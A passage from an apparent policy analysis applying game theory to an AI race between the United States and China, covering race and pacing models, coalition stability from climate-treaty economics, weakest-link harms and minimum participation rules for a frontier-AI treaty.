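| 0.1 | 4.31 | 2.79 | Preemption | Trust |
| 0.2 | 1.35 | 3.56 | Subversion | Safe Harmony |

A small lead can therefore be worse than no lead. When C is 2, equal states could keep a mutual pause, but with a lead of 0.1 the laggard would break it, and the leader would also race because it is not far enough ahead to wait. The paper does not convert months into values of Δ, so we can't tell which row fits a seven-month American lead.

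An essay in Lawfare argues that a truce makes more sense the closer a race for powerful military technology is, because both sides can then reach the technology at about the same time and keep the existing balance of power. Roussel and colleagues, however, associate the strongest temptation to sprint with near-equality. Their formulas partly support both views. Equal states can sustain a mutual pause at a lower C than unequal ones can, but a mutual race between them is also stable until C reaches 8.86. Equal states can therefore keep a pact more easily once they have one, but they depend more on trust to reach it.

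Salib (2026) argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China, as the laggard, won't accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place. In the model, a laggard that agrees to a mutual pause when the leader is 0.2 ahead keeps only a 12% chance of ever winning. It would be accepting very likely defeat in return for safety, and with W = 1 defeat is worth nothing.

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, asked the leading developers to slow down while the United States kept advanced chips from China. The New Indian Express uses Subversion to criticise this proposal. It argues that Subversion ends when the laggard comes to fear catastrophe more, and that cutting off its chips doesn't achieve this. The formulas support this argument, since a bigger lead makes the laggard slightly less willing to match a pause. But they also show a benefit that the newspaper leaves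 out. If the lead grows from 0.2 to 0.4, a laggard that races against a paused leader wins about 8% of the time instead of 38%, and the chance of catastrophe falls from about 6% to 1%. Chip controls might therefore make China's refusal to pause less dangerous even if they fail to persuade it.

### Does stopping alone make anyone safer?

Abraham and colleagues use a simpler model and reach a more pessimistic conclusion. They model two identical countries working towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that can substitute for human thinking on most or all economically and militarily relevant tasks. Each country either develops AGI at a baseline pace or accelerates by neglecting safety. The first to develop it receives *A* and the other receives a smaller amount, *B*. If only one country accelerates, the other still has a chance *x* of coming first, which is less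 than one half. If either country accelerates, both lose *c*.

Suppose coming first is worth *A* = 10, coming second is worth *B* = 2, and a country that goes slowly while its rival accelerates has a chance *x* = 0.25 of winning. If both go slowly, each has an even chance of winning and expects 6. A country that accelerates alone expects 8 − *c*, where *c* is what it loses by accelerating, so it is tempted to accelerate if *c* is below 2. In general, the game is a prisoner's dilemma when (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) is greater than *c*, and a trust game when it is smaller.

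In this model, a country never does better by slowing down alone. If its rival accelerates, slowing down yields 4 − *c* and accelerating yields 6 − *c*, so accelerating is better by 2 however large *c* is. This follows from the assumption that a single accelerating country imposes the full cost on everyone, which is also the assumption that turned Conitzer's prisoner's dilemma into a trust game. In Roussel and colleagues' model, pausing alone can be worthwhile because a paused state may still win and build safely, which reduces the danger.

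Which assumption is closer to the truth depends on how far behind the other developers are. If the United States stopped and Chinese laboratories soon built the same systems just as carelessly, the danger would be about as great as before, and Abraham and colleagues would be right. If China needed many years to build them, an American pause would give safety research time to catch up, and the danger could fall even without Chinese cooperation.

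Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) that the race is a trust problem rather than a prisoner's dilemma. As Roussel and colleagues summarise the argument, racing maximises the risks of great-power war and of losing control of AI, so mutual restraint is the only sound course for either side. In RAND's terms, Katzke and Futerman claim that *c* exceeds the gain from getting ahead. Someone who thinks the risks are small could accept the game theory and still reject their conclusion.

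Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, similarly maintain that mutual restraint is the rational choice for each state. In a trust game, this can be true and still not stop the race, because racing is also rational for a state that expects its rival to race. Much therefore depends on whether outsiders can verify and audit limits on frontier development, as their sequel, *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, claims. A state that can check on its rival has a reason to expect restraint. White House adviser David Sacks said of China that "we don't have trust and we can't verify", according to Associated Press' *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026). Sacks also said that China had already rejected slowing down, although Cui Tiankai, a former Chinese ambassador to Washington, called that same week for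 more dialogue on AI.

Writing in Fortune (2026), Boris Babic and Brian Wong also compare the competition to a stag hunt, but in their version the countries cooperate to avoid dangerous misunderstandings and to gain from trade. Two countries could do both while building AI as fast as they can, so even if Babic and Wong are right, it doesn't follow that a limit on frontier AI is a trust game too.

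### When the race lasts for years

States can watch each other and change their minds. In a second version of their model, Abraham and colleagues let the countries choose again every round until AGI arrives. One strategy is for both to go slowly, with each threatening to accelerate permanently if the other ever speeds up.

Suppose the payoffs are those of the earlier prisoner's dilemma, with *c* = 1, and AI brings in the same income at either pace until AGI arrives. Going slowly is worth 6. A country that cheats expects 7 if AGI arrives in that round. If it doesn't, the rival retaliates and the cheat expects only 5 from then on. With a 10% chance of AGI per round, cheating is worth 0.1 × 7 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.2, so both countries hold back. With a 60% chance, cheating is worth 6.2, so neither country holds back.

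Retaliation works only while there is time for it. The same governments could keep an agreement when AGI seemed distant and break it when AGI seemed close, even if neither their values nor the danger had changed. Another study, RAND's *Can AGI Rivals Hold Back?*, reaches the same conclusion with a model in which rivals can also cheat in secret. In that model, punishment loses its deterrent effect as AGI approaches, and only measures that affect a cheater's position after AGI may still work.

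The income countries earn before AGI arrives also matters. If careful development earns more than a mutual race, because customers trust the products or because accidents are rare, restraint is easier to sustain. If racing earns more, a long wait for AGI may not help, since countries that hold back give up income in every round. Abraham and colleagues do not specify these amounts.

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) starts from a game in which the United States and China would gain most from cooperation but end up sabotaging each other. Playing the game repeatedly makes the competition worse, as do the prospects of AI "wonder weapons" and pre-emptive strikes. Conditions that could support cooperation appear only when Root adds existential risks that build up over time.

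In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) let two companies change speed at any moment, from 0 (a full pause) to 1 (a full race). Safety research advances steadily at a speed in between. There is no risk of disaster while the more advanced company stays within what safety research can handle. Beyond that limit, a disaster could end both companies' profits at any time, and going further never makes it less likely. A company's profit rises with its own capability and falls with its rival's, but both gain if they advance together.

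When the risk of disaster is low, both companies race, and no lasting joint pause is stable. When the risk is high, the only equilibrium is pacing, which means keeping the frontier close to what safety research can handle. In between, racing and pacing are both equilibria, so the outcome depends on what each company expects the other to do. This is the first-mover problem again, except that a company that slows down can speed up as soon as it sees the other pull ahead.

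Suppose, for illustration, that the companies' profits grow by 10% a year when both race, safety research advances at half the speed of racing, and crossing the safety line brings a constant risk of disaster. Pacing themselves to stay within the line cuts growth to 5%. The two companies together do better by pacing once the risk exceeds about 5% a year. The boundaries of the three regions also depend on what each company could gain by passing the other.

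Fudenberg and Koh's pacing strategy treats the company that is behind quite differently than Roussel and colleagues do. That company always races to catch up, while the leader goes a certain distance past the safety line and then waits until either safety research or its rival catches up. The follower's race adds no danger because only the most advanced system creates risk. A pact modelled on this strategy would answer Salib's objection by letting China close the gap before both countries stopped, but the United States would have to accept losing its lead.

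Under this strategy, companies that are level with each other pause if they are only a little past the safety line, but keep racing if they are far past it. Dangerous systems stay dangerous during a pause in the model, so stopping late means a long, costly wait with the risk still present. If the same is true of states, an agreement could become harder to reach the longer they put it off.

Patience, faster safety research and a greater risk of disaster all favour pacing. But if risk rises in proportion to the distance past the line, companies can remain stuck in a race even when safety research moves at almost full speed.

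Secrecy makes pacing harder. Companies often have more capable systems in-house than they have released, so Fudenberg and Koh also consider what happens when new capabilities stay hidden for a fixed time. If a company races in secret for six months while its rival stands still, it gains a six-month lead before the rival can react. A longer delay allows a bigger lead, which makes cheating more tempting. Armstrong and his co-authors had warned about rivals knowing too much, but their result concerns knowing exactly who is ahead, which can encourage a desperate sprint. Fudenberg and Koh's concerns seeing that a rival has started to cheat, which makes retaliation possible.

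Fudenberg and Koh say only that their results might apply to competition between the United States and China. The companies in their model care about a disaster only because it would end their profits. Pacing would be easier to support if they also counted the harm to everyone else, as a government should. But a state may value being ahead for its own sake, and because governments have armies, a rival's lead could harm it far more than lost sales would harm a company.

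### What the models take for granted

A state acts on its leaders' beliefs about the danger, which may be wrong. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge this and argue that the perceived cost of losing control is rising. They cite the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause, which drew more than 30,000 signatures, a poll that year in which 43% of respondents were at least somewhat concerned that AI could cause human extinction, and the declaration on AI risks that 28 countries signed at Britain's Bletchley Park summit. These examples show that concern spread among researchers and the public and that governments responded to it. They are much weaker evidence of what Trump or Xi would give up to avoid a catastrophe.

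A difference in beliefs can matter as much as a lead. If two states are equal, but one government thinks racing carries a 15% risk and the other thinks 1%, the sceptical government's lower threshold is about 38 and its higher one about 171, assuming racing is still just as useful for winning. If both governments put C at 10, the worried one pauses alone and the sceptical one races. The result looks like Subversion, but neither state is ahead, and the way to end it would be to share evidence about the risk.

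The 15% figure also makes the model's states look more cautious than real ones. Many people would consider human extinction more than nine times as bad as winning the race would be good. Two equal governments that shared that view, and believed in a 15% chance of something that bad, would both have paused by now without a treaty. Real governments haven't, which suggests that they think the risk is far smaller, think a catastrophe would be less severe, or don't make decisions as they do in the model.

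The last of these is probably at least part of the explanation, because governments are not single players. Roussel and colleagues note that an American administration faces an election every four years, so it may prefer a policy that helps it keep power to one that serves the country in the long run. A president who paused AI would also be held responsible for the lost investment immediately, while nobody would see the catastrophe he avoided. Companies have their own reasons to race, and RAND points out that a state can't prove its restraint to a rival if it doesn't know what its own AI industry is doing.

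The researchers chose the payoffs rather than measuring them, and both models assume that coming first is worth more than coming second. Abraham and colleagues admit that a country might do better by letting its rival pay for the breakthrough and then copying it. They also suggest that China may care more about spreading AI through its economy than about building the most advanced models. In the earlier example, suppose coming second were worth 6 to China and only 2 to the United States. China's gain from accelerating alone would then be 1 and America's 2. If accelerating also reduced each country's payoff by 1.5, China would hold back as long as the United States did, but the United States would accelerate even if China held back. That is the opposite of what American opponents of a treaty expect, and the model can't be used to determine which is right.

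Roussel and colleagues also assume that the race ends when one state succeeds. In reality, the loser might go on to build a superintelligence and lose control of it, so even a careful leader's victory might not end the danger. That would make pausing alone less attractive than their thresholds imply. They leave out other countries too. Based on earlier work on AI races, they expect that adding more countries would shrink the range in which a pause is rational.

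## How many countries would join if each were free to stay out?

A treaty between two countries requires both to join. When more countries are involved, one can stay out and still benefit from a treaty among the others. Economists have studied this temptation since the early 1980s, first among companies that fix prices and later among countries that share pollution. They usually find that unless members get some extra reward or outsiders face some penalty, very few countries join a demanding treaty, and treaties with nearly universal membership tend to require little.

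### The stability test

The test economists use comes from a study of cartels. d'Aspremont, Jacquemin and colleagues (1983), in *On the stability of collusive price leadership*, consider an industry of identical firms, some of which form a cartel and produce less to raise the price. The other firms sell at the same high price without cutting output, so each earns more than any cartel member. This may tempt every member to leave.

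But a firm that leaves and produces more also pushes the price down. If the cartel is small, the firm may find that it earns less outside than it did inside. Let M(k) be what each member gets when the group has k members, and O(k) what each outsider gets. The group is internally stable if no member gains by leaving:

M(k) ≥ O(k − 1)

It is externally stable if no outsider gains by joining:

O(k) ≥ M(k + 1)

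A coalition is stable if no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining. d'Aspremont and colleagues prove that every industry with a finite number of firms has at least one stable coalition. If a coalition starts with one member and outsiders join one at a time, as long as each gains by joining, the process must stop, at the latest when every firm is in. No member then gains by leaving, because the last firm gained by joining and the firms are identical. The proof doesn't show that the coalition will be large, however. In the paper's example, it stops growing at three firms, whether the industry has four firms or four thousand.

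Ten years later, Carraro and Siniscalco (1993), in *Strategies for the international protection of the environment*, applied the test to countries negotiating over pollution. They also required that members do better with the treaty than without it. They found that coalitions meeting both conditions exist but tend to include only a fraction of the negotiating countries. Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, reached a similar conclusion about treaties that no outside authority can enforce. He used one model of a single decision to join and another of a relationship that continues indefinitely. In both, treaties improve little on having no agreement when many countries share the resource.

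### Ten countries and one treaty

Barrett's 1995 report for the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, *The economics of international agreements*, contains a pollution example with ten identical countries. The same arithmetic can describe restraint in AI.

Each country chooses an amount of restraint, *q*. Every unit of restraint is worth *b* to each of the ten countries, whoever supplies it. A country loses *cq*²/2 from its own restraint, so each further unit brings a larger loss than the last. A country acting alone adds restraint until the loss from the next unit would exceed *b*, which happens at *q* = *b*/*c*. Treaty members also count the benefit to one another, so each member of a treaty with *k* members chooses *k* times as much.

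To keep the numbers simple, let *b*²/*c* equal 1. The restraint of all ten countries is then worth k² + 10 − k to each of them. A member's own share costs it k²/2 and an outsider's costs 1/2, which leaves:

- for each member, k²/2 + 10 − k
- for each outsider, k² + 10 − k − 1/2

| Members | Each member gets | Each outsider gets | A member that left would get |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 9.5 | – |
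| 2 | 10 | 11.5 | 9.5 |
| 3 | 11.5 | 15.5 | 11.5 |
| 4 | 14 | 21.5 | 15.5 |
| 7 | 27.5 | 51.5 | 39.5 |
| 10 | 50 | – | 81.5 |

The largest stable treaty has three members. A member of a treaty of four could raise its payoff from 14 to 15.5 by leaving. A member of a treaty of three would get 11.5 whether it stayed or left, and no outsider would want to become the fourth member, because its payoff would fall from 15.5 to 14. (A treaty of two is also stable if a country with nothing to gain or lose by joining stays out. Barrett's FAO report assumes that it joins.) Members of a treaty of k countries would gain by leaving unless (k − 1)(k − 3) is zero or less, which is true when k is 1, 2 or 3. This condition doesn't depend on the total number of countries, so the largest stable treaty would still have three members in a world of 190 countries.

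The stable treaty has three members and gives the ten countries a combined total of 143. They would get 95 without a treaty and 500 if all joined, so the stable treaty achieves only about 12% of the possible gain.

Larger treaties fall apart because the remaining members would hurt themselves by punishing a departure severely. When a country leaves a treaty of ten, it saves 49.5 by easing its own restraint. The other nine have one fewer partner to benefit, so each cuts its restraint slightly, from ten times the basic amount to nine. Their cuts and the leaver's own reduce the leaver's benefit by only 18. In a treaty of three, a country that leaves saves 4 but loses 4 in benefit, so it gains nothing overall.

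In this example, a country loses nothing by joining first. If it joins alone, it does what it would have done anyway and still gets 9.5, and it gains once a second country joins. But every country would rather be one of the seven outsiders, which get 15.5 each, than one of the three members, which get 11.5 each. Each therefore has reason to wait for others to volunteer, and the report concedes that it isn't obvious how any three would come to join. Differences between countries would help, because those with the most to gain from joining would be the most likely to volunteer.

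The first member loses nothing only because the treaty's terms begin mild and tighten as others join. A fixed ceiling on training, like the one in MIRI's draft, would restrict its first member as much as its fortieth. A country that accepted it alone would bear nearly the whole burden and gain very little safety, unless the treaty took effect only once enough others had joined.

### Why the most valuable treaties attract the fewest members

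*A Theory of International Cooperation* (Barrett, 1998) generalizes the finding. In its model, each country either cooperates or doesn't, and cooperation among all of them holds only when it would achieve little.

Suppose there are 150 countries, and cooperating costs a country 149 but gives 1 to every country, itself included. If all cooperate, each gains 1 overall. If one leaves, the other 149 only break even by continuing, so their threat to give up is believable. Carrying it out would leave the country that left with nothing too, so all 150 stay in.

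Now suppose that each country that cooperates loses only 4 and gives 3 to every country, including itself. If all cooperate, each gets 446. If one leaves, it gets 447, a gain of 1, and the others keep cooperating because they still get 443 each. Every other member has the same reason to leave, so countries keep leaving until only two members remain. Those two get 2 each and everyone else gets 6, which leaves every country at least 440 worse off than if all had cooperated.

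Many real treaties fit this pattern. *International environmental agreements reconsidered*, a chapter in Barrett's FAO report, describes a plant protection convention that 81 countries had signed but that required little beyond a national inspection office and a standard certificate. The Montreal Protocol, which phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, is both demanding and almost universal, but an American government study in 1988 estimated that the United States would gain $1,373 billion by meeting the treaty's terms even if no other country did, at a cost of $21 billion. Barrett infers that much of the reduction in these chemicals would have happened without a treaty, although he credits the treaty's trade rules and its payments to poorer countries with giving other countries a reason to join.

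The September 2026 call for control of frontier models, which is popular but not binding, resembles the plant protection convention. A treaty like MIRI's would be at the other extreme. If the danger is as great as the treaty's supporters believe, the gains from cooperation are enormous, and Barrett expects the fewest members when gains are that large. A government worried enough to pause alone would be in the position of the United States on ozone, but no leading AI power has acted as though it were in that position.

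Barrett also separates staying out of a treaty from cheating on it. Some scholars hold that states generally keep their treaty promises, while others answer that they do so because they avoid promising anything difficult. Even when Barrett assumes that every member complies perfectly, the number of members in his model barely changes, because compliance gives no country a reason to join. A member can do no more harm by cheating than by leaving, so a threat strong enough to keep members from leaving also keeps them from cheating.

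Even perfect verification, the focus of much of the debate about an AI agreement, wouldn't give a country a reason to sign if it preferred to let others hold back. Barrett's argument assumes that everyone can see what each country is doing, so secret AI projects remain a separate problem.

### What if one departure ended the treaty?

Not all economists accept that stable coalitions are small. In *Co-operation vs. Free Riding in International Environmental Affairs*, Tulkens (1997) contrasts the pessimistic view of Barrett, Carraro and Siniscalco with the optimistic view he developed with Parkash Chander, that a treaty that includes every country can last.

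The two camps disagree about what the remaining countries do after one leaves. In the ten-country example, the country that leaves gets 81.5 because the other nine keep cooperating. Chander and Tulkens (1997), in *The Core of an Economy with Multilateral Environmental Externalities*, assume instead that the remaining countries split up and each acts in its own interest. The country that left then gets 9.5, less than the 50 it had as a member, so no country leaves.

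The nine might not carry out their threat to split up. Each gets 41.5 if they stay together and 9.5 if they split up, so each would lose 32 by carrying it out. Once the departure had happened, they would be tempted to drop the threat and save what they could. Barrett raises this objection to harsh punishments in general. Countries can always renegotiate, so a punishment deters only if the countries imposing it wouldn't jointly prefer to call it off.

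Chander (2003), in *The Gamma-Core and Coalition Formation*, defends the optimistic view by assuming that countries care about the final outcome rather than the next step. Grabisch, Parilina and colleagues (2026), in *Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation*, describe this kind of farsightedness as a middle position, which they credit to Diamantoudi and Sartzetakis. A farsighted country thinking of leaving should work out who would leave next, rather than assume that everyone else will stay or that the treaty will collapse.

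That changes the result in the ten-country example. A treaty of four still fails, since a member can leave and be an outsider to a stable treaty of three. But a treaty of five holds. If one member left, another would follow, the treaty would shrink to three, and the first to leave would get 15.5 instead of 17.5. By the same reasoning, a treaty of six or seven shrinks to five, but a treaty of eight holds, because each member gets 34 and would eventually get only 29.5 by leaving. A treaty of ten would shrink to eight. The ten countries would then get 403 altogether, compared with 143 when each looks only one step ahead.

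Farsightedness does more to keep a large treaty together than to start one. A country outside a three-member treaty gets 15.5. If it joined, it would get 14 if nobody followed and 17.5 if one more country did. To join, it therefore needs some confidence that another will follow, even though all ten countries would be far better off in the end.

The threat to dissolve the treaty is believable when the remaining members have their own reasons to stop cooperating. Barrett found real treaties that worked like this. In 1911 the United States, Russia, Japan and Britain (acting for Canada) agreed to ban the hunting of fur seals at sea. If one of them violated the ban and they couldn't agree on a remedy, any party could give notice to end the whole treaty nine months later. A fisheries convention between the United States, Canada and Japan ended if any of the three withdrew. A locust-control agreement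 between Afghanistan, India, Iran and Pakistan would end if fewer than three members were left, unless the last two chose to continue. Killing locusts at home achieves little if a neighbour lets them breed, so a country whose neighbours gave up would probably give up as well.

An AI treaty that included both the United States and China would have the same property. If either left and resumed building, the other would very likely resume too, even if it had no wish to punish anyone, because continuing to pause might mean losing the race. Each could therefore expect its own departure to end the treaty. But if Norway or Kenya left, the United States and China would not give up a worthwhile agreement. The optimistic theory therefore applies to the two countries that matter most, but only after both have joined.

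### How AI differs from pollution

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) suggests that climate agreements offer lessons for AI, such as sharing technology and helping poorer countries pay, but notes that AI moves faster, involves more kinds of actors and affects competition more immediately. These differences and a few others each change what the coalition models imply.

It is encouraging that very few countries can build frontier AI, whereas almost all emit carbon dioxide. If only three could build it, a stable treaty of three would include all of them. With the payoffs from the ten-country example but only three countries, each would get 4.5 with a full treaty and 2.5 without one, and none would gain by leaving. Barrett likewise concluded that treaties can achieve the most on problems that involve few countries.

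The number three is unreliable, however, because it depends on the particular formula for benefits and costs. Other formulas in Barrett's FAO report produce stable treaties with anything from no members to all of them, and in the example where cooperating costs 4, the number is two. The number of states able to build dangerous systems will also probably grow as algorithms improve and hardware becomes cheaper. An agreement that two governments could sustain today might fail once six could break it.

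A treaty with many members may also achieve little. Grabisch and colleagues cite work by Pavlova and de Zeeuw on countries that differ both in how much they gain from polluting and in how much pollution harms them. Large coalitions can then be stable, but only if they include countries that contribute little to the common good. An AI treaty could likewise attract a hundred governments with no frontier laboratories and hardly slow the technology, although some of those countries would matter because they supply chips or host data centres.

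Governments may not be the right units to count. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), which draws on role-playing exercises, describes races between companies, between state-backed companies, and directly between states. In a coalition model, a country that joins does what it agreed to do, but a real government would first have to make its companies comply.

The most discouraging difference is that an outsider may win the race, whereas in the ten-country example it gains only by avoiding the cost of restraint. Hoel's pollution model has a milder form of this problem, the offsetting that climate economists call leakage. Carraro and Marchiori (2004) observe in *Endogenous Strategic Issue Linkage in International Negotiations* that leakage makes the incentive to free-ride even stronger.

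A small winner's advantage is enough to break up the treaty of three. Suppose that whenever at least two countries hold back under a treaty, each outsider gains an extra 1 by getting ahead of them. A member of the treaty of three could then leave and get 12.5 instead of 11.5, and the largest stable treaty has two members. If each member also loses 1 by falling behind, both get 9, which is less than the 9.5 they would get with no treaty, so they abandon the treaty too. An advantage of 1 is tiny compared with the 50 that every country would get if all ten joined, and in a real race the advantage could be far larger. However, members that saw an outsider pulling ahead might start racing again and deprive it of its lead, so leaving looks attractive only if they would be slow to respond.

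Members of an AI treaty might act against countries that stay out, whereas the standard models assume that outsiders are left alone. Scher and colleagues envisage that, under MIRI's draft, members could escalate to other ways of disrupting a project if export controls failed. Katzke and Futerman's *The Manhattan Trap* quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, as writing that states should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. No climate treaty threatens anything similar. Such threats could make staying out much less attractive to a weak country, but they would be hard to believe if made against a nuclear power.

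### If one outsider is enough to cause the harm

In most models of pollution, each country's restraint helps a little, and the benefit depends on the total. But if one disastrous AI project is enough to ruin the outcome for every country, as in Conitzer's second game, restraint by nine of ten capable states would do very little good while the tenth kept building.

Economists call this a weakest-link problem, because the result depends on whoever does the least. Caparrós and Finus compare it with the ordinary case, in which contributions add up, in *Coalition Formation to Provide Public Goods under Weakest-link Technology*. Conitzer's two games show the difference for two players, and the table below extends them to three states. Each figure is one state's payoff. A state gains 1 by building. In the left half, each project causes every state 0.75 in expected damage. In the right half, the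 first project causes every state 2 in damage, and further projects cause no more.

| How many of the other two build | Harms add up: hold back | Harms add up: build | One is enough: hold back | One is enough: build |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | −1 |
| One | −0.75 | −0.5 | −2 | −1 |
| Both | −1.5 | −1.25 | −2 | −1 |

When the harms from each project add up, a state always does 0.25 better by building than by holding back, so the game is still a prisoner's dilemma. When one project is enough to cause the full harm, it is still a trust game, but now a state does better to hold back only if both of the others do. It can't free-ride on their restraint, because its own project would destroy the safety they provide. A stable treaty therefore includes all of the capable states or none of them. If only two of the three joined, they would get −2 each while the third built.

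So states are no longer tempted to free-ride, but each now has to trust all the others. With these payoffs, a state should hold back only if it thinks there is at least a 50% chance that all the others will. If the others decide independently, each must be at least 50% likely to hold back when there is one other capable state, about 71% when there are two, and about 93% when there are nine. An agreement would be easiest to reach while few states could build these systems, because each new capable state would make restraint riskier for the rest.

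Katzke and Futerman see the AI race as a trust problem and infer that a treaty would probably need little enforcement if governments are rational. Caparrós and Finus (2020), in *Public good agreements under the weakest‐link technology*, similarly find that identical players don't need to coordinate their policies. When players differ, coordination matters but fails unless some compensate others.

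Capable states differ, especially in how dangerous they think AI is. Suppose one of the three believes the damage would be 0.5 instead of 2. It expects to gain 0.5 by building even if the others hold back, so it builds. The other two expect this, so they build as well and get −1 each. They would gain by paying the sceptic to hold back, since it would accept anything above 0.5 and the two of them would save 2 in total. Evidence that changed its mind would cost less. Because one unconvinced government is enough to restart the race, agreement on the danger matters more here than it does for pollution.

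AI probably poses both kinds of harm. The harms from cyberattacks and accidents with today's systems add up, so every country's precautions help, but countries are still tempted to free-ride. The loss of control that MIRI fears is closer to the weakest-link case. Even so, if outsiders were many years behind, restraint by the leading states would still delay the danger, and the outsiders could benefit from that delay without contributing. The trust game fits best when several states are close to building the same dangerous system.

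### Coalition models made for AI

Hardly anyone has applied these methods to AI. There seems to be no published model of how many countries in a large group would join a treaty limiting frontier AI. Most existing work concerns two players, as in the race models of Roussel and colleagues.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) comes closer than most papers to answering this question. It models a leading country and a follower that each decide whether to enter an agreement, when monitoring is costly and secret progress is possible. Cooperation is possible only if each country's gain from the agreement at least equals the cost of enough monitoring to deter cheating, so whether there is an agreement depends on the country that gains less.

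*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) contains a deliberately simple model of whether states would abandon an AI treaty. In the model, a treaty is most stable when being the first to leave does the least to improve a state's chance of winning the race. The paper concludes that an agreement that relies on inspection would probably be more stable, even though a member could abandon it suddenly, because the defector would find it harder to build up a large lead. The model also implies that states are less likely to leave an agreement that removes more of the danger.

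A proper coalition model for AI would have to include this winner's advantage, the number of states that can build frontier systems, disagreement among states about the danger, and the possibility that members start racing again when someone leaves. Each of these can change the number of members from a few to all or none, so the climate results are not a basis for forecasting how many states would join an AI treaty.

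## Can a treaty that binds no one until enough have joined solve the problem?

Most large treaties contain a minimum participation rule, a clause under which the treaty binds no one until a stated number, share or list of states has joined. A government that is afraid to restrain itself alone can then join without that risk.

Suppose an AI treaty requires ten ratifications. The first state to ratify changes its laws and deposits its instrument of ratification, the document recording its consent, with whoever keeps the treaty's records. It can go on training models as before because, as Diallo notes in a comparison of entry-into-force clauses, even a state that has finished ratifying is not bound until the threshold is met. The same is true of the second to ninth states. Once the tenth ratifies, there is usually a short waiting period before the treaty binds all ten on the same day. Until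 then, the duty not to defeat the treaty's purpose, which begins at signature, still applies, but only if entry into force isn't unduly delayed.

Such a treaty is similar to an assurance contract, in which people pledge money for a project and the pledges lapse unless there are enough of them. Many crowdfunding sites work this way. *Reaching for the Threshold* (2025) treats minimum participation rules as an answer to uncertainty about whether other states are willing to cooperate. But a crowdfunding campaign usually has a deadline, and backers get their money back if it falls short. Treaties usually stay open for ratification indefinitely, so a reluctant state can keep the others waiting for decades.

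### What the rule changes between two rivals

In one example from the race model of Roussel and colleagues, two equal states each received a payoff of 0.50 if both paused and −0.18 if both raced. A state that paused alone received −0.31. Pausing was worthwhile for a state only if there was at least a 31% chance that its rival would pause too.

A treaty that takes effect only once both states ratify removes that need. If the rival refuses, the state that ratified first isn't bound, so it keeps racing and gets −0.18, as it would have anyway. If the rival also ratifies, the first state gets 0.50, so ratifying first can't leave it worse off.

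Such a treaty would also solve Conitzer's prisoner's dilemma, but only if both states comply. It keeps a state from being bound alone, but a state that ratified and then built in secret would still gain 1/4 and leave its partner with −3/4.

Such a treaty also works badly when one side would pause without it, which is Hoel's bargaining problem again. In the Subversion case, with a lead of 0.2 and a catastrophe twice as bad as a win is good, the laggard prefers a joint pause to a joint race. But it gets 0.21 by racing against a paused leader and only 0.12 from a joint pause, so it will ratify only if it believes that the leader would otherwise keep building.

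### Ten countries and two thresholds

With more than two countries, the threshold also determines how many can free-ride. In the ten-country example, the largest stable treaty without a threshold had three members.

Now suppose the treaty takes effect only if all ten join. A country that refuses gets 9.5, because there is no treaty, instead of the 81.5 it would have gotten by free-riding on the other nine. If all ten join, each gets 50, so every country joins if it expects the others to.

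If the threshold is seven, each of the seven members gets 27.5 and each of the three outsiders gets 51.5. None of the seven wants to drop out before the treaty starts, since a country that did would get only 9.5. But an eighth country would cut its payoff from 51.5 to 34 by joining, so the treaty stays at seven. Every country does far better than under a treaty of three, but each would prefer to be one of the three outsiders.

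If the ten countries ratify one at a time, the first three to refuse convincingly have the advantage, because the other seven must then choose between joining and having no treaty. The outcome is worse if all ten decide at once and can't agree on who stays out. Each then joins with a probability of about 60%, the point at which no country gains by becoming more or less willing, and at least seven join only about 37% of the time. McEvoy makes the general point in *Not It* that coalitions create incentives to free-ride when they don't need everyone.

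Requiring all ten countries to ratify avoids that contest, but it depends on the same doubtful threat as Chander and Tulkens's theory. If nine had ratified, they would do better to change the rule than to drop the treaty. The tenth country would therefore benefit from refusing if it thought the chance of the others giving in was more than about 56%. To prevent this, the threshold needs to be hard to amend, although that also makes it hard to correct if it was set wrongly.

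### How countries would choose the threshold

Countries that plan to free-ride can still support a minimum-participation rule, even though it makes free-riding harder. *Endogenous Minimum Participation in International Environmental Treaties* (Carraro, Marchiori and Oreffice, 2003) studies this with a three-stage game in which countries set the minimum number of members, then decide whether to sign, and then choose their policies. Only some of the countries sign, just enough to meet the minimum, and that threshold holds the treaty together.

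In the ten-country example, a country that is certain to stay out gets 15.5 if three others form a treaty, 51.5 if seven do and 81.5 if nine do, so it wants the highest threshold that can be met without it. A country that doesn't yet know whether it will be in or out can average over both possibilities. It then expects 14.3 from a threshold of three, 34.7 from seven and 50 from ten, so it votes for ten. *Minimum Participation Rules with Heterogeneous Countries* (Weikard, Wangler and Freytag, 2015) also finds that requiring full participation would be efficient when countries differ.

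McEvoy, Cherry and Stranlund (2011), in *The Endogenous Formation of Coalitions to Provide Public Goods*, tested agreements of this kind in a laboratory with twelve groups of six people. In each of 20 rounds, a group voted on how many members an agreement would need to take effect, and each person then decided whether to join while watching the others' decisions. Everyone started with 10 units. If the agreement took effect, each member paid 10 units, and in the basic version every member's payment gave each of the six people 4.5 units. Full membership therefore left each person with 27 units, compared with 10 without an agreement.

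In half of the groups, every payment brought this benefit, so the best result required all six players to pay. These groups chose a threshold of six in 86 of 120 rounds, and agreements with all six members formed in most rounds. In the other half, payments after the third brought no further benefit, so the best agreement had three members. Each member would end up with 13.5 and each free-rider with 23.5. These groups reached an agreement in only just over half of their rounds. Three-member agreements formed in 23% of rounds and wasteful six-member ones in 18%. Even when a group had set the threshold at three, a three-member agreement formed only about half the time.

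Someone who blocked a three-member agreement gave up 3.5 units to avoid being one of three people paying for a benefit that all six would share. McEvoy and colleagues attribute this to a dislike of unequal outcomes. The published version, *Endogenous Minimum Participation in International Environmental Agreements* (2015), concludes that concerns about fairness may impede treaties whose thresholds allow free-riding.

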